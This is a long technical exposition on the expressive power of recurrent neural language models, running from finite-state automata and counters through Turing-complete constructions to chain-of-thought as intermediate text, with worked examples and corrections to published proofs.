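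For the nested brackets, $K = 2$ and the network has $2m\lceil\log_2(k+1)\rceil$ neurons. It doesn't have to store the opposite bits, because the output weights and constants can compute the opposite of a bit $x$ as $1-x$. In the example with 100,000 bracket types, the Elman network shrinks from 300 neurons to 102.

An $n$-gram model needs only one copy, because every symbol shifts the stack in the same way and goes into the top slot. For example, a trigram model over $\{a,b\}$ remembers the last two symbols. If 00 encodes an empty slot, 01 encodes $a$ and 10 encodes $b$, the hidden state after $ab$ is $(1,0,0,1)$, with the latest symbol first. When another $a$ arrives, the shift gives $(0,0,1,0)$, the input matrix adds $(-1,1,0,0)$, and the Heaviside function returns $(0,1,1,0)$, which encodes $a$ followed by $b$.

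Svete and colleagues conclude that recurrent networks have no built-in bias toward hierarchical languages, since they can represent $n$-gram models just as compactly. They don't determine exactly which automata have compact representations or study whether training finds those representations.

The third condition excludes most $n$-gram models. Svete and colleagues use the softmax bottleneck to prove that some automata meet the first two conditions but need about as many neurons as there are symbols. For Heaviside networks, the log-odds argument gives a much larger bound. A trigram model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 2.5 billion states, one for each pair of preceding tokens. If its probabilities are chosen at random, a Heaviside network needs about one neuron per state to represent it exactly. Minsky's construction uses about that many, because only one token leads into each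 state.

A trigram model that meets all three conditions needs only 32 neurons. Its output matrix and constants contain about 1.65 million numbers, while an unrestricted trigram table has $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ entries.

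## What does precision that grows with the string add?

The networks in the last two sections store each hidden value in a fixed number of bits, so they have finitely many hidden states. If the number of bits can grow with the length of the string, a network can represent language models that no finite-state machine defines. Logarithmic growth is enough for counting, and linear growth is enough to represent every PFSA, including those with no deterministic equivalent.

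### Counting

The grammar from earlier that gives $a^nb^n$ the probability $2^{-(n+1)}$ is beyond every PFSA, but a ReLU network with three neurons can match it. Let $s_t$ be 1 if the $t$-th symbol is $a$ and $-1$ if it is $b$. All three neurons start at 0, and

$$x_t = \text{ReLU}(x_{t-1} + s_t), \quad w_t = \text{ReLU}(x_{t-1} + s_t - 1), \quad f_t = \text{ReLU}(-s_t).$$

The neuron $x$ counts the $a$'s that have no matching $b$ yet. The difference $x - w$ is 1 if this count is positive and 0 if it is zero, and $f$ is 1 if the last symbol was $b$. We give $a$ the score $-2f$, $b$ the score $x - w - 1$ and EOS the score $w - x$, then apply sparsemax to these scores.

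| Prefix | Scores for $a$, $b$, EOS | Next-symbol distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0, −1, 0 | $a$ ½, EOS ½ |
| Only $a$'s | 0, 0, −1 | $a$ ½, $b$ ½ |
| Some $b$'s, count above zero | −2, 0, −1 | $b$ 1 |
| Some $b$'s, count zero | −2, −1, 0 | EOS 1 |

The string $aabb$ therefore has probability $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot 1 \cdot 1 = \tfrac18$, as in the grammar. The network needs $w$ because the scores are linear in the hidden state, and no linear function of $x$ alone can have one value at zero and a different, constant value at all positive counts.

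Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, compare how different recurrent networks count. A single neuron in a ReLU Elman network cannot hold a negative count, so Weiss et al. use two neurons per counter, one for increments and one for decrements, and compare the difference with zero.

An LSTM counts in its memory cell, which it updates by the rule $c_t = f_t c_{t-1} + i_t \tilde c_t$. The gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ lie between 0 and 1, and the candidate $\tilde c_t$ lies between $-1$ and 1. If both gates are 1 and the candidate is 1 or $-1$, the count goes up or down by one. If only $f_t$ is 1, the count stays the same, and if both gates are 0, it resets to zero.

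The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is similar to the LSTM but uses one gate, $z_t$, in place of the LSTM's $f_t$ and $i_t$. Its rule is $h_t = z_t h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t)\tilde h_t$, so it can keep the whole old value only by adding nothing. The result is a weighted average of numbers between $-1$ and 1, so it stays in that range. For the same reason, an LSTM can't use a single neuron as a counter if its gates are tied so that $i_t = 1 - f_t$. An Elman network with tanh activation also keeps its hidden values between $-1$ and 1.

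A GRU could still record a count by dividing a hidden value by $k$ at every symbol. But storing $k^{-n}$ after $n$ symbols takes about $n\log_2 k$ bits, so precision must grow linearly with the string's length, and the GRU cannot multiply by $k$ to count back down.

Another idea is to spread the count over several neurons as binary digits, with positive values for 1 and negative values for 0. Weiss and colleagues prove that an Elman network cannot do this if one symbol raises the count and another lowers it. From a count of 1, the two symbols lead to 2 and 0, or 010 and 000, so the middle neuron must receive more input from the raising symbol. From a count of 3, they lead to 4 and 2, or 100 and 010, so it must receive less. But the difference between the two symbols' inputs to the neuron is the same in every state. The proof excludes only this encoding. Minsky's construction can still count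 up to any fixed limit, with one neuron for each pair of a count and a symbol.

Papers use "finite precision" in different senses. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that Elman networks with finite precision recognise exactly the regular languages, and its construction uses ReLU. Weiss and colleagues say that finite-precision ReLU networks can count without limit, which would take them beyond the regular languages. The 2019 proof assumes a fixed number of bits, while an unlimited counter needs about $\log_2 n$ bits after $n$ symbols. Svete and colleagues therefore classify the models of Weiss and colleagues as having logarithmic precision.

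### Do trained networks count?

In 2018 Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten hidden units to accept or reject strings. For the language $a^nb^n$ they trained on values of $n$ up to 100. The LSTM generalised well up to $n = 256$. The GRU wrongly accepted $a^nb^{n+1}$ from $n = 39$, well inside the training range, and rejected $a^nb^n$ above $n = 198$. For $a^nb^nc^n$ they trained up to $n = 50$. The LSTM was correct up to $n = 100$, but the GRU wrongly accepted strings such as $a^9b^{10}c^{12}$.

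They also tested both networks on 1,000 strings per language, most of them with slightly unequal counts. The LSTM scored 100% on $a^nb^n$ and 98.6% on $a^nb^nc^n$, and the GRU scored 87.0% and 86.9%. Individual LSTM cells rose and fell with the counts, but the gates never reached exactly 0 or 1. A cell might go up by 0.99 for each $a$ and down by 0.98 for each $b$, so errors build up on long strings.

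Newer recurrent designs have counting problems too. State-space models with non-negative multipliers, including Mamba, cannot track a count modulo an even number. Nowak and colleagues say a 2024 proof of this kind by Sarrof and colleagues prompted the design of more expressive linear networks.

### What counters cannot do

LSTMs and ReLU Elman networks can simulate any machine that has finitely many states and $k$ counters, which it can raise, lower, reset and compare with zero. After $n$ symbols, such a machine with $|Q|$ states has at most $|Q|(2n+1)^k$ configurations. Weiss and colleagues use this bound to show that no such machine can recognise palindromes with a marked centre, such as $abbxbba$. To check the second half, the machine must be in a different configuration for each of the $2^n$ possible first halves of length $n$. A machine with ten states and three counters has at most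 689,210 configurations after 20 symbols, but there are 1,048,576 possible first halves of that length.

The same argument applies to language models. The number of possible hidden states in a real-time network with logarithmic precision grows only polynomially with $n$, so the network cannot represent any language model whose support is this set of palindromes.

### A hierarchy of recurrent designs

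*A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* (Merrill, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) ranks RNN designs by two criteria. One is space, the number of bits needed to distinguish all the configurations a network can reach on strings of up to $n$ symbols. The other is whether the network is rationally recurrent, meaning that a weighted finite automaton can compute each hidden value. A weighted automaton is like a PFSA, but its weights can be any rational numbers, including negative ones. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) notes that the restricted form of rationally recurrent networks can reduce the computation the recurrence needs.

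Merrill and colleagues apply these criteria to saturated networks, the limit a network approaches as all its weights are multiplied by a number that grows without bound. The growing weights push the output of every sigmoid and tanh to its extreme values.

| Design | Space | Rationally recurrent? |
|---|---|---|
| Elman with tanh, GRU, convolutional network | Constant | Yes |
| Quasi-recurrent network (QRNN) | Logarithmic | Yes |
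| LSTM | Logarithmic | No |
| Weighted finite automaton | Linear | Yes |

A QRNN is an LSTM whose gates depend on the last few input symbols instead of the hidden state, so it updates its counters without using their current values. An LSTM can use those values, for example to compute $\max(i-j, 0)$ on the string $a^ib^j$ by closing its input gate when it reads a $b$ and the count is zero.

No weighted automaton can compute this function. The value that an $N$-state weighted automaton assigns to $a^ib^j$ is the product of a row of $N$ numbers that depends only on $i$ and a column of $N$ numbers that depends only on $j$, so the table of all these values has rank at most $N$. The table of $\max(i-j,0)$ has infinite rank. The neuron $x$ in the three-neuron network computes the same function on these strings, so ReLU Elman networks are not rationally recurrent either.

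The difference matters for recognition too. A saturated LSTM can recognise the language of all strings that start with $a^nb^n$ for some $n \ge 1$ and then continue in any way, by detecting when its count returns to zero. A one-layer saturated QRNN cannot, however powerful the classifier that reads its final state. If its gates depend only on the current symbol, it ends in the same state on $abab$, which is in the language, and $baab$, which is not. Any counter that a symbol resets is reset during the shared ending $ab$, which erases any earlier difference. Any other counter adds up the same updates in both strings. Merrill and colleagues prove the general case with longer strings, and they show that a second layer removes the problem if the language also includes the empty string.

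Their 2020 experiments used ordinary, unsaturated networks trained on strings of 64 symbols. On this language, the LSTM and a two-layer QRNN made no errors at that length, while one-layer QRNNs did no better than always guessing the more common answer. (The authors later reported updated experiments in an appendix.)

Merrill and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the hierarchy by showing that none of these networks can compute every function that weighted automata can, even without saturation. Their example maps a binary string to its value, such as 101 to 5. The value can double with every symbol, but the hidden values of tanh networks and GRUs stay between $-1$ and 1, and LSTM and QRNN cells grow only linearly. The theorem does not cover ReLU Elman networks, where the single neuron $h_t = \text{ReLU}(2h_{t-1} + y_t)$ computes the value exactly but needs linear precision.

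### A probability for every state

In their paper on lower bounds, Svete and colleagues prove that ReLU Elman networks with linear precision can represent every PFSA. A non-deterministic automaton can be in several states after the same prefix, so their network stores a number for each state. This is the joint probability that the automaton generates the prefix and ends in that state. As in Minsky's construction, there is one neuron for each pair of a state and a symbol:

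$$h(y_{\le t})_{(q,y)} = \begin{cases} p(q, y_{\le t}) & \text{if } y = y_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

(The theorem as printed has $y_{<t}$ on the right, but the proof establishes this version.)

The entry of $U$ in row $(q',y')$ and column $(q,y)$ is the probability that the automaton in state $q$ emits $y'$ and moves to $q'$. The product $Uh_{t-1}$ therefore contains the new joint probabilities for every symbol that could come next. The network has to keep those for the arriving symbol and set the rest to 0. The input matrix adds 1 to the neurons of the arriving symbol, and the bias subtracts 1 from every neuron. If a neuron's entry in $Uh_{t-1}$ is $p$, it receives $p + 1 - 1 = p$ if it belongs to the arriving symbol and $p - 1$ otherwise. Since $p$ is a probability, $p - 1$ is never positive, so ReLU turns it into 0.

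We can run this on the automaton for $ab^nc$, which has no deterministic equivalent. Its four states are the initial state 0, states 1 and 2, and state 3, which it enters after $c$, so the network has 12 neurons. At the start, the neuron $(0,a)$ is 1. When $a$ arrives, $(1,a)$ and $(2,a)$ become 0.5. When $b$ arrives, $Uh$ gives 0.45 for $(1,b)$, 0.05 for $(2,b)$ and 0.5 for $(3,c)$. The mask leaves the first two unchanged and turns the third into $\text{ReLU}(0.5 - 1) = 0$.

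| Prefix | Value for state 1 | Value for state 2 | Precision in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| $ab$ | 9/20 | 1/20 | 9 |
| $abb$ | 81/200 | 1/200 | 15 |
| $abbb$ | 729/2000 | 1/2000 | 21 |

Each further $b$ adds about 6.5 bits. In general, let $M$ be a common denominator of all the weights and initial values. After $t$ symbols, every hidden value is a whole number divided by $M^{t+1}$, and none is larger than 1, so the precision grows at most linearly in $t$. Svete and colleagues instead use an induction that assumes a sum of fractions needs no more bits than the number of terms times the bits in the longest term. This is false for $\tfrac13 + \tfrac15 = \tfrac{8}{15}$, but the common-denominator argument doesn't need the assumption.

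The hidden state has $|Q||\Sigma|$ neurons, as in Minsky's construction, but $|Q|$ can be exponentially smaller, because the network simulates the non-deterministic automaton directly.

### Turning the hidden state into a distribution

Each column of the output matrix $E$ contains the next-symbol distribution of one state. After $ab$, the product $Eh$ is 0.41 for $b$, 0.09 for $c$ and 0 for $a$ and EOS. These numbers add up to 0.5, the probability of the prefix $ab$, so we divide by 0.5 to get the next-symbol probabilities, 0.82 for $b$ and 0.18 for $c$.

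Applying sparsemax directly gives the wrong answer. It adds 0.125 to all four numbers, so $c$ gets 0.215, and $a$ and EOS get 0.125 each even though neither can come next. Svete and colleagues give two output functions that work:

- The network divides the hidden state by the sum of its entries, multiplies by $E$ and applies sparsemax, which leaves the result unchanged.
- The network takes the logarithm of each entry of $Eh$, with $\log 0 = -\infty$, and applies softmax, which undoes the logarithm and divides by the total.

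Neither is the linear output layer of the earlier sections, since one needs a division and the other a logarithm.

### Some automata need linear precision

The example $ab^nc$ does not need linear precision if the output function can be arbitrary, because a network could count the $b$'s with logarithmic precision and compute the probability of $c$ from the count. The following three-state automaton, which is not in the paper, does need linear precision.

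- In state A, it stops with probability ½. It emits 0 with probability ¼ and stays in A, or emits 1 with probability ¼ and moves to A or B with equal chances.
- In state B, it emits $c$ with probability ½ and then stops in a third state. It emits 1 with probability ¼ and stays in B, or emits 0 with probability ¼ and moves to A or B with equal chances.

It starts in A. Let $x$ be the chance that it is in B after a string of 0s and 1s. A further 0 changes $x$ to $x/2$, and a further 1 changes it to $(1+x)/2$. So $x$ is the binary fraction whose digits are the string read backwards. After 110, for example, $x$ is 0.011 in binary, or $\tfrac38$. The chance that $c$ comes next is $x/2$, which differs for each of the $2^n$ strings of length $n$.

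A network that represents this language model must have a different hidden state for each of these strings. With $D$ hidden values of $k$ bits each, it has roughly $2^{Dk}$ possible hidden states, so $k$ must be at least about $n/D$. Real-time networks with logarithmic precision therefore cannot represent every PFSA, whatever their output function. Conversely, the three-neuron network for $a^nb^n$ represents a language model that no PFSA can, so neither class contains the other.

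### Approximation with an ordinary output network

Elman networks that use softmax with finite scores can approximate any PFSA to within any total variation distance $\epsilon > 0$. Svete and colleagues prove this for networks whose output function is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a feed-forward network that alternates linear layers with an activation function. Their proof has four steps.

1. Add a small number $\delta$ to every transition and stopping probability of the automaton, including those that are zero, and rescale. The new automaton gives every string a positive probability, so all the logarithms are finite. If $\delta$ is small enough, its distribution is close to the original.
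2. Build the recurrent network for the new automaton as before.
3. Choose a finite set of strings that has nearly all of the probability. On their prefixes, the probabilities stay above some positive number $\xi$. By a theorem of Allan Pinkus (1999), an MLP with one hidden layer can approximate the logarithm there as closely as we like.
4. An error in the scores changes the probability of a string by an amount at most proportional to its length. Since the set is finite, a small enough error keeps the total difference small. The remaining strings have little probability under either model.

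The paper's argument for the third step has a gap because it assumes that all hidden values are positive, but the mask sets most of them to exactly zero. We can repair this by making the first layer of the MLP compute $Eh$, which gives one positive number for each symbol and for EOS. The MLP then only has to approximate the logarithm of single numbers between $\xi$ and 1.

As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the recurrent part keeps its size and only its weights change, but the MLP has to grow. The paper gives no bound on the MLP's size, but with the repair we can estimate it. The MLP needs about $\ln(1/\xi)/\sqrt{8\eta}$ ReLU units per symbol to approximate the logarithm between $\xi$ and 1 to within $\eta$ using straight pieces. If $\xi = 10^{-100}$ and $\eta = 10^{-4}$, this is about 8,100 units, and reducing $\eta$ to $10^{-6}$ raises it to about 81,000. A smaller $\epsilon$ also requires longer strings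 in the finite set, which lowers $\xi$.

### Why floating-point numbers are not enough

The hidden values in this construction add up to the probability of the prefix, which usually shrinks exponentially as the string grows. If every symbol has a probability of about one in ten, the total after 45 symbols is about $10^{-45}$, close to the smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number, about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$. Within another symbol or two, every neuron is zero and the output function divides zero by zero. With 64-bit numbers, this happens after about 324 symbols.

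The mask can make a value round to zero much earlier. If a chip computes $p + 1$ before subtracting 1, it rounds $p$ to a multiple of $2^{-23}$, or about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$. In the $ab^nc$ example, the value for state 2 then becomes zero at the seventh $b$. Adding the 1 and the $-1$ first avoids this.

Software for hidden Markov models usually prevents underflow by rescaling the state probabilities after every symbol. An Elman network cannot do this because its update contains no division. Even with rescaling, the results would not be exact. In the automaton with states A and B, the chance of being in B gains a binary digit with every symbol, and a 32-bit number has only 24 significant bits. The lost digits change the chance of $c$ by less than one in ten million, so the network would still be a good approximation.

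Weiss and colleagues raise a similar objection to constructions that store a stack in a single neuron, because a 32-bit number can hold only about 15 symbols. A counter needs far less precision, since a 32-bit floating-point number can count exactly up to $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216.

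## What can a network compute with unlimited precision and time?

Deployed recurrent networks store each hidden value in a fixed number of bits and take one step per symbol. Cotterell and colleagues point out that these limits make them no more powerful than finite-state machines, but that a network can simulate a Turing machine if its hidden values can be fractions of any length and it can take any number of empty steps between symbols. Extra time alone is not enough, because a network with finitely many hidden states remains a finite-state machine however many steps it takes.

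### Storing a stack in one number

A Turing machine needs unlimited memory, which a network of fixed size can only store in the digits of its hidden values. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, stored a stack in a single hidden value, using base 4. Nowak and colleagues explain the method in base 10, which is easier to read. A 0 on the stack becomes the digit 1, a 1 becomes the digit 3, and the top of the stack is the first digit after the decimal point. A stack with 1 on top of 0 is therefore stored as 0.31, and an empty stack as 0.

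If $x$ is the stored number and $f$ is the saturated sigmoid, each stack operation takes one linear function followed by $f$:

| Operation | Formula | Result for $x = 0.31$ |
|---|---|---|
| Push 0 | $f(x/10 + 1/10)$ | 0.131 |
| Push 1 | $f(x/10 + 3/10)$ | 0.331 |
| Read the top | $f(10x - 2)$ | 1 |
| Test whether the stack holds anything | $f(10x)$ | 1 (it does) |
| Pop a 1 | $f(10x - 3)$ | 0.1 |
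| Pop a 0 | $f(10x - 1)$ | Meaningless, since the top is 1 |

The digits 1 and 3 leave a gap between stacks with 0 on top, which are numbers between 0.1 and 0.134, and stacks with 1 on top, which are at least 0.3. So $10x - 2$ is negative when the top is 0 and at least 1 when the top is 1. With ordinary binary digits, the gap would shrink as the stack grew, because a 1 followed by zeros is ½ and a 0 followed by $n-1$ ones is $\tfrac12 - 2^{-n}$. To tell these apart, the network would need a weight of about $2^n$, but its weights can't grow with the stack. A stack of zeros would also be the same number as an empty stack.

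The network must apply one of these operations at each step, but an Elman network can't multiply a hidden value by a control signal. Like the bracket networks described earlier, it computes every operation in parallel and suppresses all but one by subtraction. Let $c$ be a neuron that is 1 if the machine should push a 0, and 0 otherwise. The neuron $f(x/10 + 1/10 + c - 1)$ then holds the new stack if $c = 1$. If $c = 0$, its input is negative, so it holds 0. Each of the other operations has a similar neuron. Only one of these neurons can be non-zero, so the next update adds them to get the new stack.

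### Simulating a Turing machine

Two stacks can represent a Turing machine's tape, so the network needs two stack neurons, neurons for the state, and neurons that read the stacks and select the operations. With these, Siegelmann and Sontag proved that networks with rational weights can compute every function that a Turing machine can compute. If the machine takes $T$ steps on an input $w$, the network takes $4T$ updates plus a number proportional to the length of $w$. A single network with 1,058 neurons can run any program. An earlier construction by Jordan Pollack multiplied hidden values by each other, and Pollack conjectured that a universal network needs such products, but the suppression trick makes them unnecessary.

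Siegelmann and Sontag call this a linear-time simulation, but *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* clarifies that the time is linear in the machine's running time, not in the length of the string. A Turing machine can run for any length of time on a short input, so the network can too.

In 2021 Chung and Siegelmann, in *Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks*, simplified the construction and reduced it to three updates per machine step. The first update combines the state with the symbol under the head. This combination determines the machine's move, so the second update sets the new state and writes the new tape into temporary neurons, and the third copies the tape back. A machine with $|Q|$ states and $|\Gamma|$ tape symbols takes

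$$2|\Gamma| + \lceil \log_2 |Q| \rceil + |Q||\Gamma| + 5$$

neurons. There is a universal Turing machine with six states and four symbols, so $8 + 3 + 24 + 5 = 40$ neurons are enough to run any program. This small machine is slow, however, and takes on the order of $T^6$ steps to imitate $T$ steps of another machine.

Chung and Siegelmann also show how to avoid long fractions. They attach two stacks of extra neurons to a 54-neuron network, and each neuron in the stacks holds a fixed number of tape symbols. The 54-neuron network handles only the symbols near the head, and the stacks gain neurons as the tape grows. This bounds the precision, but the result is no longer an Elman network of fixed size.

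The theorem requires rational weights. Siegelmann and Sontag note that with arbitrary real weights, networks can compute any function on strings, including functions that no program computes, although this may take exponential time. A real number has infinitely many digits, so the $n$-th digit of a single weight could encode whether the $n$-th program halts, and the network would only have to read that digit. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* reports an infinite hierarchy of classes between rational-weight and real-weight networks, depending on how many neurons hold real values.

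### From computing functions to assigning probabilities

The 1992 theorem covers networks that compute an output from an input without randomness. Deterministic Turing machines recognise the same sets of strings as non-deterministic ones, so Siegelmann and Sontag only needed to simulate a deterministic machine. A language model, however, must reproduce the probabilities of random choices and do its extra computation while generating a string. Nowak and colleagues (2023) adapted the construction to this setting by connecting PTMs to networks with empty steps through a chain of intermediate machines.

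| Link | Equivalence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| PTMs and rational PTMs | Weak | Fair coin flips produce other probabilities only as sums over many paths |
| Rational PTMs and 2PDAs | Strong | The extra steps all have probability one |
| From a 2PDA that is deterministic in its output to a network with empty steps | Strong | Each move of the 2PDA matches one output of the network |
| From a network with empty steps to a 2PDA | Weak | The proof matches the total weight of each string, not the individual runs |

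The proof that rational PTMs and 2PDAs are equivalent has a small flaw. Nowak and colleagues let the probabilities of a 2PDA's moves depend only on the state and the top of the first stack. But to imitate a leftward movement of the head, the 2PDA must transfer the top symbol of the second stack to the first, so the move has to depend on that symbol too. The proof works under the usual definition, which lets moves depend on the tops of both stacks. The network's moves can depend on both because it reads both stacks.

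To turn a 2PDA into a network, Nowak and colleagues add an output matrix to Chung and Siegelmann's network. Each column corresponds to a combination of a state and a stack top, and contains the probabilities of the possible outputs for that combination, including $\varepsilon$. The network samples an output and feeds it back in as the next input. If the 2PDA is deterministic in its output, the sampled output determines the next move, so the network can carry it out. The network needs a few updates between moves to change its stacks, and it emits $\varepsilon$ with probability one during these updates. This doesn't change the weight or the output of the run, so the runs of the two models still match one to one.

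A machine with one stack can recognise palindromes with a marked centre, such as $abxba$, but no machine with counters can. Suppose a machine emits $a$, $b$ or $x$ with probability ⅓ each, pushing 0 onto its stack for each $a$ and 1 for each $b$. Once it emits $x$, it must empty its stack.

| Prefix | Stack neuron | Next visible output |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | $a$, $b$ or $x$, each ⅓ |
| $a$ | 0.1 | $a$, $b$ or $x$, each ⅓ |
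| $ab$ | 0.31 | $a$, $b$ or $x$, each ⅓ |
| $abx$ | 0.31 | $b$ |
| $abxb$ | 0.1 | $a$ |
| $abxba$ | 0 | EOS |

The network gives $abxba$ the probability $\tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac13 = \tfrac1{27}$, as the machine does.

### Random choices that emit nothing

Nowak and colleagues state in their introduction that networks with rational weights and unbounded computation time define exactly the same semimeasures as PTMs. But their theorems show only that every such network has an equivalent PTM, and that networks can be constructed for 2PDAs that are deterministic in their output.

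This restriction still allows many random choices, because a machine can use empty steps to go through its possible moves one at a time. For example, the first $a$ in the automaton for $ab^nc$ leads to state 1 or state 2 with probability ½ each. A network can emit $a$ immediately with probability ½ and enter state 1. Otherwise it emits $\varepsilon$, then emits $a$ with certainty and enters state 2. The string is the same in both cases, but the timing of the $a$ determines the state. The same method works for every PFSA because each of its moves emits a symbol, so even Heaviside networks can represent every PFSA if they can take empty steps.

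The method fails when a machine makes a random choice without emitting anything, for example if it flips a coin and writes the result on its stack. Both outcomes emit $\varepsilon$, and the network's next hidden state depends only on its current one and the emitted symbol, so the network reaches the same state either way. An obvious remedy is to use two kinds of empty symbol, one for each outcome. Nowak and colleagues leave open whether networks with only one kind can match every PTM.

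Recurrent networks that use sparsemax can define every semimeasure that a PTM defines, by an argument that is not in the paper. Icard proved that PTMs define exactly the enumerable semimeasures, so we only need a network for an arbitrary enumerable semimeasure. The network simulates a deterministic Turing machine that approximates the weights of all strings from below, and it emits $\varepsilon$ with probability one while the machine computes these approximations. From time to time the machine finds that a string's weight exceeds the probability the network has given it so far. Let $R$ be the probability that the network has not yet emitted anything visible. The machine knows $R$ exactly because it chose all the earlier probabilities.

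- The machine picks a binary fraction $x$ such that $xR$ is at most the missing weight and very close to it. Since all the missing weights together never exceed $R$, there is always a suitable $x$ between 0 and 1.
- The network copies $x$ into a hidden value one bit at a time, starting with the last bit. For each bit it halves the value, and it adds ½ if the bit is 1.
- The network emits the first symbol of the string with probability $x$, or EOS if the string is empty, and $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-x$.
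- If a symbol comes out, the network prints the rest of the string with certainty and stops. If $\varepsilon$ comes out, the machine continues its search.

Suppose the machine finds a weight of ¼ for $a$ and then ½ for $b$. The network emits $a$ with probability ¼, which leaves $R = \tfrac34$. To give $b$ exactly ½ it would need $x = \tfrac23$, which is not a binary fraction, so it might use $x = \tfrac58$. This gives $b$ probability $\tfrac{15}{32}$, and later rounds add the missing $\tfrac1{32}$. Every string receives its exact weight in the limit. The output probability in this network is a hidden value, whereas the network of Nowak and colleagues reads its probabilities from a fixed table. The statement in their introduction is therefore true for sparsemax networks, although their theorems don't establish it.

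### From a network back to a machine

Nowak and colleagues prove that no network with empty steps is more powerful than a PTM by adding up the probabilities of the runs that produce a given string, as in the proof for PTMs. The partial sums are rational, so the network defines an enumerable semimeasure, which some PTM and some 2PDA also define.

This equivalence is weak because Icard's PTM chooses a random number and looks up the string it belongs to, so its runs don't correspond to the network's. No other proof could make it strong for all networks. Consider a network over $\{a\}$ with a single neuron that starts at ½ and halves with every symbol. If its value is $h$, the network emits $a$ with probability $h$ and stops with probability $1-h$. It has a single run for each string, with probability

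$$p(a^n) = 2^{-n(n+1)/2}\left(1 - 2^{-(n+1)}\right).$$

In lowest terms, this fraction has numerator $2^{n+1} - 1$. By Fermat's little theorem, every odd prime divides at least one of these numerators. A 2PDA has finitely many moves, each with a rational probability, so only finitely many primes can divide the numerators of its path weights. Therefore, no 2PDA can match the network's runs.

### What changes with softmax

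The construction of a network from a 2PDA uses sparsemax. Nowak and colleagues suggest that softmax would also work with the logarithms of the probabilities, as in the earlier constructions, but this violates their assumption that all weights are rational. The logarithm of a positive rational number other than 1 is irrational, because $e^r$ is irrational for every non-zero rational $r$.

Softmax gives two symbols the probabilities ⅔ and ⅓ only if their scores differ by $\log 2$, which is irrational, so a network whose finite scores are all rational can't produce these probabilities in one step. If it can also use scores of $-\infty$, it can still reach them with the coin-flipping procedure from earlier, emitting $\varepsilon$ whenever a flip doesn't settle the outcome, but this gives only weak equivalence.

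The argument about arbitrary semimeasures also works for softmax with scores of $-\infty$ if we replace the saturated sigmoid with ReLU. ReLU allows scores of any size, so softmax can get as close as we like to any probability between 0 and 1. The machine can then only approximate $R$, but well enough to keep every string's probability below its weight and make it converge to that weight.

If the output function is softmax, the partial sums are no longer rational, so the proof in the other direction needs a small change. A program can instead compute the sums to any accuracy and round them down, which means the semimeasure is still enumerable.

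### Writing intermediate text

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, a technique known as chain-of-thought reasoning. Nowak, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, treat empty steps as a form of it. In their definition, a model generates text over an enlarged alphabet, in which each symbol contains a piece of the final output, a piece of working, or both. A simple finite-state program then deletes the working. The probability of an output $y$ is the sum over all texts that leave $y$ after the deletion:

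$$p_{\text{CoT}}(y) = \sum_{x \,\in\, \phi^{-1}(y)} p(x),$$

where $\phi$ is the deletion program. A network with empty steps is the special case in which all the working consists of copies of one symbol. Such a symbol only records that a step took place, while symbols from a larger alphabet can also record the result of a random choice.

This makes a difference even at constant precision. A Heaviside network can generate symbols that combine a letter with a state of a PFSA, so that the text records the path. For the automaton that generates $ab^nc$, the string $abc$ can come from two texts:

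- $(a,1)\,(b,1)\,(c,3)$, with probability $0.5 \cdot 0.9 \cdot 0.1 = 0.045$
- $(a,2)\,(b,2)\,(c,3)$, with probability $0.5 \cdot 0.1 \cdot 0.9 = 0.045$

Deleting the states gives $abc$ the correct probability, 0.09. The last symbol of the text contains the automaton's state, so the network doesn't need a memory and its recurrence matrix $U$ can be zero.

Nowak and colleagues also prove the converse. A constant-precision recurrent network is a deterministic PFSA over the enlarged alphabet, and deleting parts of its output still gives a PFSA. Constant-precision networks with intermediate text therefore represent exactly the language models of PFSAs. Such a network can't use its text as a tape, however much it writes, because it can't reread it.

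With unlimited precision, a network that generates intermediate text can match any PTM while following its runs directly. Each symbol of the text records a complete move of the 2PDA: the symbols it pops and pushes, the visible symbol it emits, and a state. Different silent moves therefore look different in the text, so the network can identify which one it sampled. As printed, the construction records the state the move starts from, but it should record the state the move leads to, because two moves may differ only in that state.

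In these constructions, the working alternates with the output and uses different symbols. Nowak and colleagues also describe a version with a single alphabet, in which the machine does all its computation first, marks the end with a separator, and then prints the whole string. The deletion program removes everything up to the separator. This version is closer to how people use reasoning models, which typically finish their working before they answer.

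The paper contains similar theorems for transformers, the architecture of most current language models. A transformer can look back at earlier text, so it doesn't have to store the tape in its hidden values. Each symbol of its text records what the Turing machine wrote and which way the head moved. One layer adds up the movements to find the head's current position, and the next layer finds the last symbol written there. The hidden values only have to encode positions in the text, so their precision grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. After a million steps, the transformer needs a few dozen bits of precision, while a recurrent network may need a million digits to store its stack.

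## What can a network represent if it must emit a symbol at every step?

Deployed recurrent language models emit a symbol at every computation step. The upper bound from the last section also covers them, but it is loose because a Turing machine can compute for any number of steps between two symbols. Nowak and colleagues add a lower bound, a class of machines that these real-time networks can simulate.

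### Real-time deterministic machines

The class consists of the real-time deterministic 2PDAs and Turing machines defined earlier, which take no empty steps and have at most one move for each symbol they could emit next. A 2PDA's next-symbol distribution depends only on its state and the top symbol of its first stack, while a Turing machine's depends only on its state and the symbol under its head. Both can use any rational probabilities. If they could flip only one fair coin per step, every string of $n$ symbols they generate would have probability $2^{-n}$.

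The definition needs a small correction because, taken literally, it excludes even $p(a^n) = 2^{-(n+1)}$. These machines halt by entering the final state, which they can only do while emitting a symbol. If a machine can halt after $a$, determinism rules out a second move that emits $a$ and continues, so no longer string beginning with $a$ can have positive probability. We can fix this by giving each combination of state and top symbol its own stopping probability, as in a PFSA.

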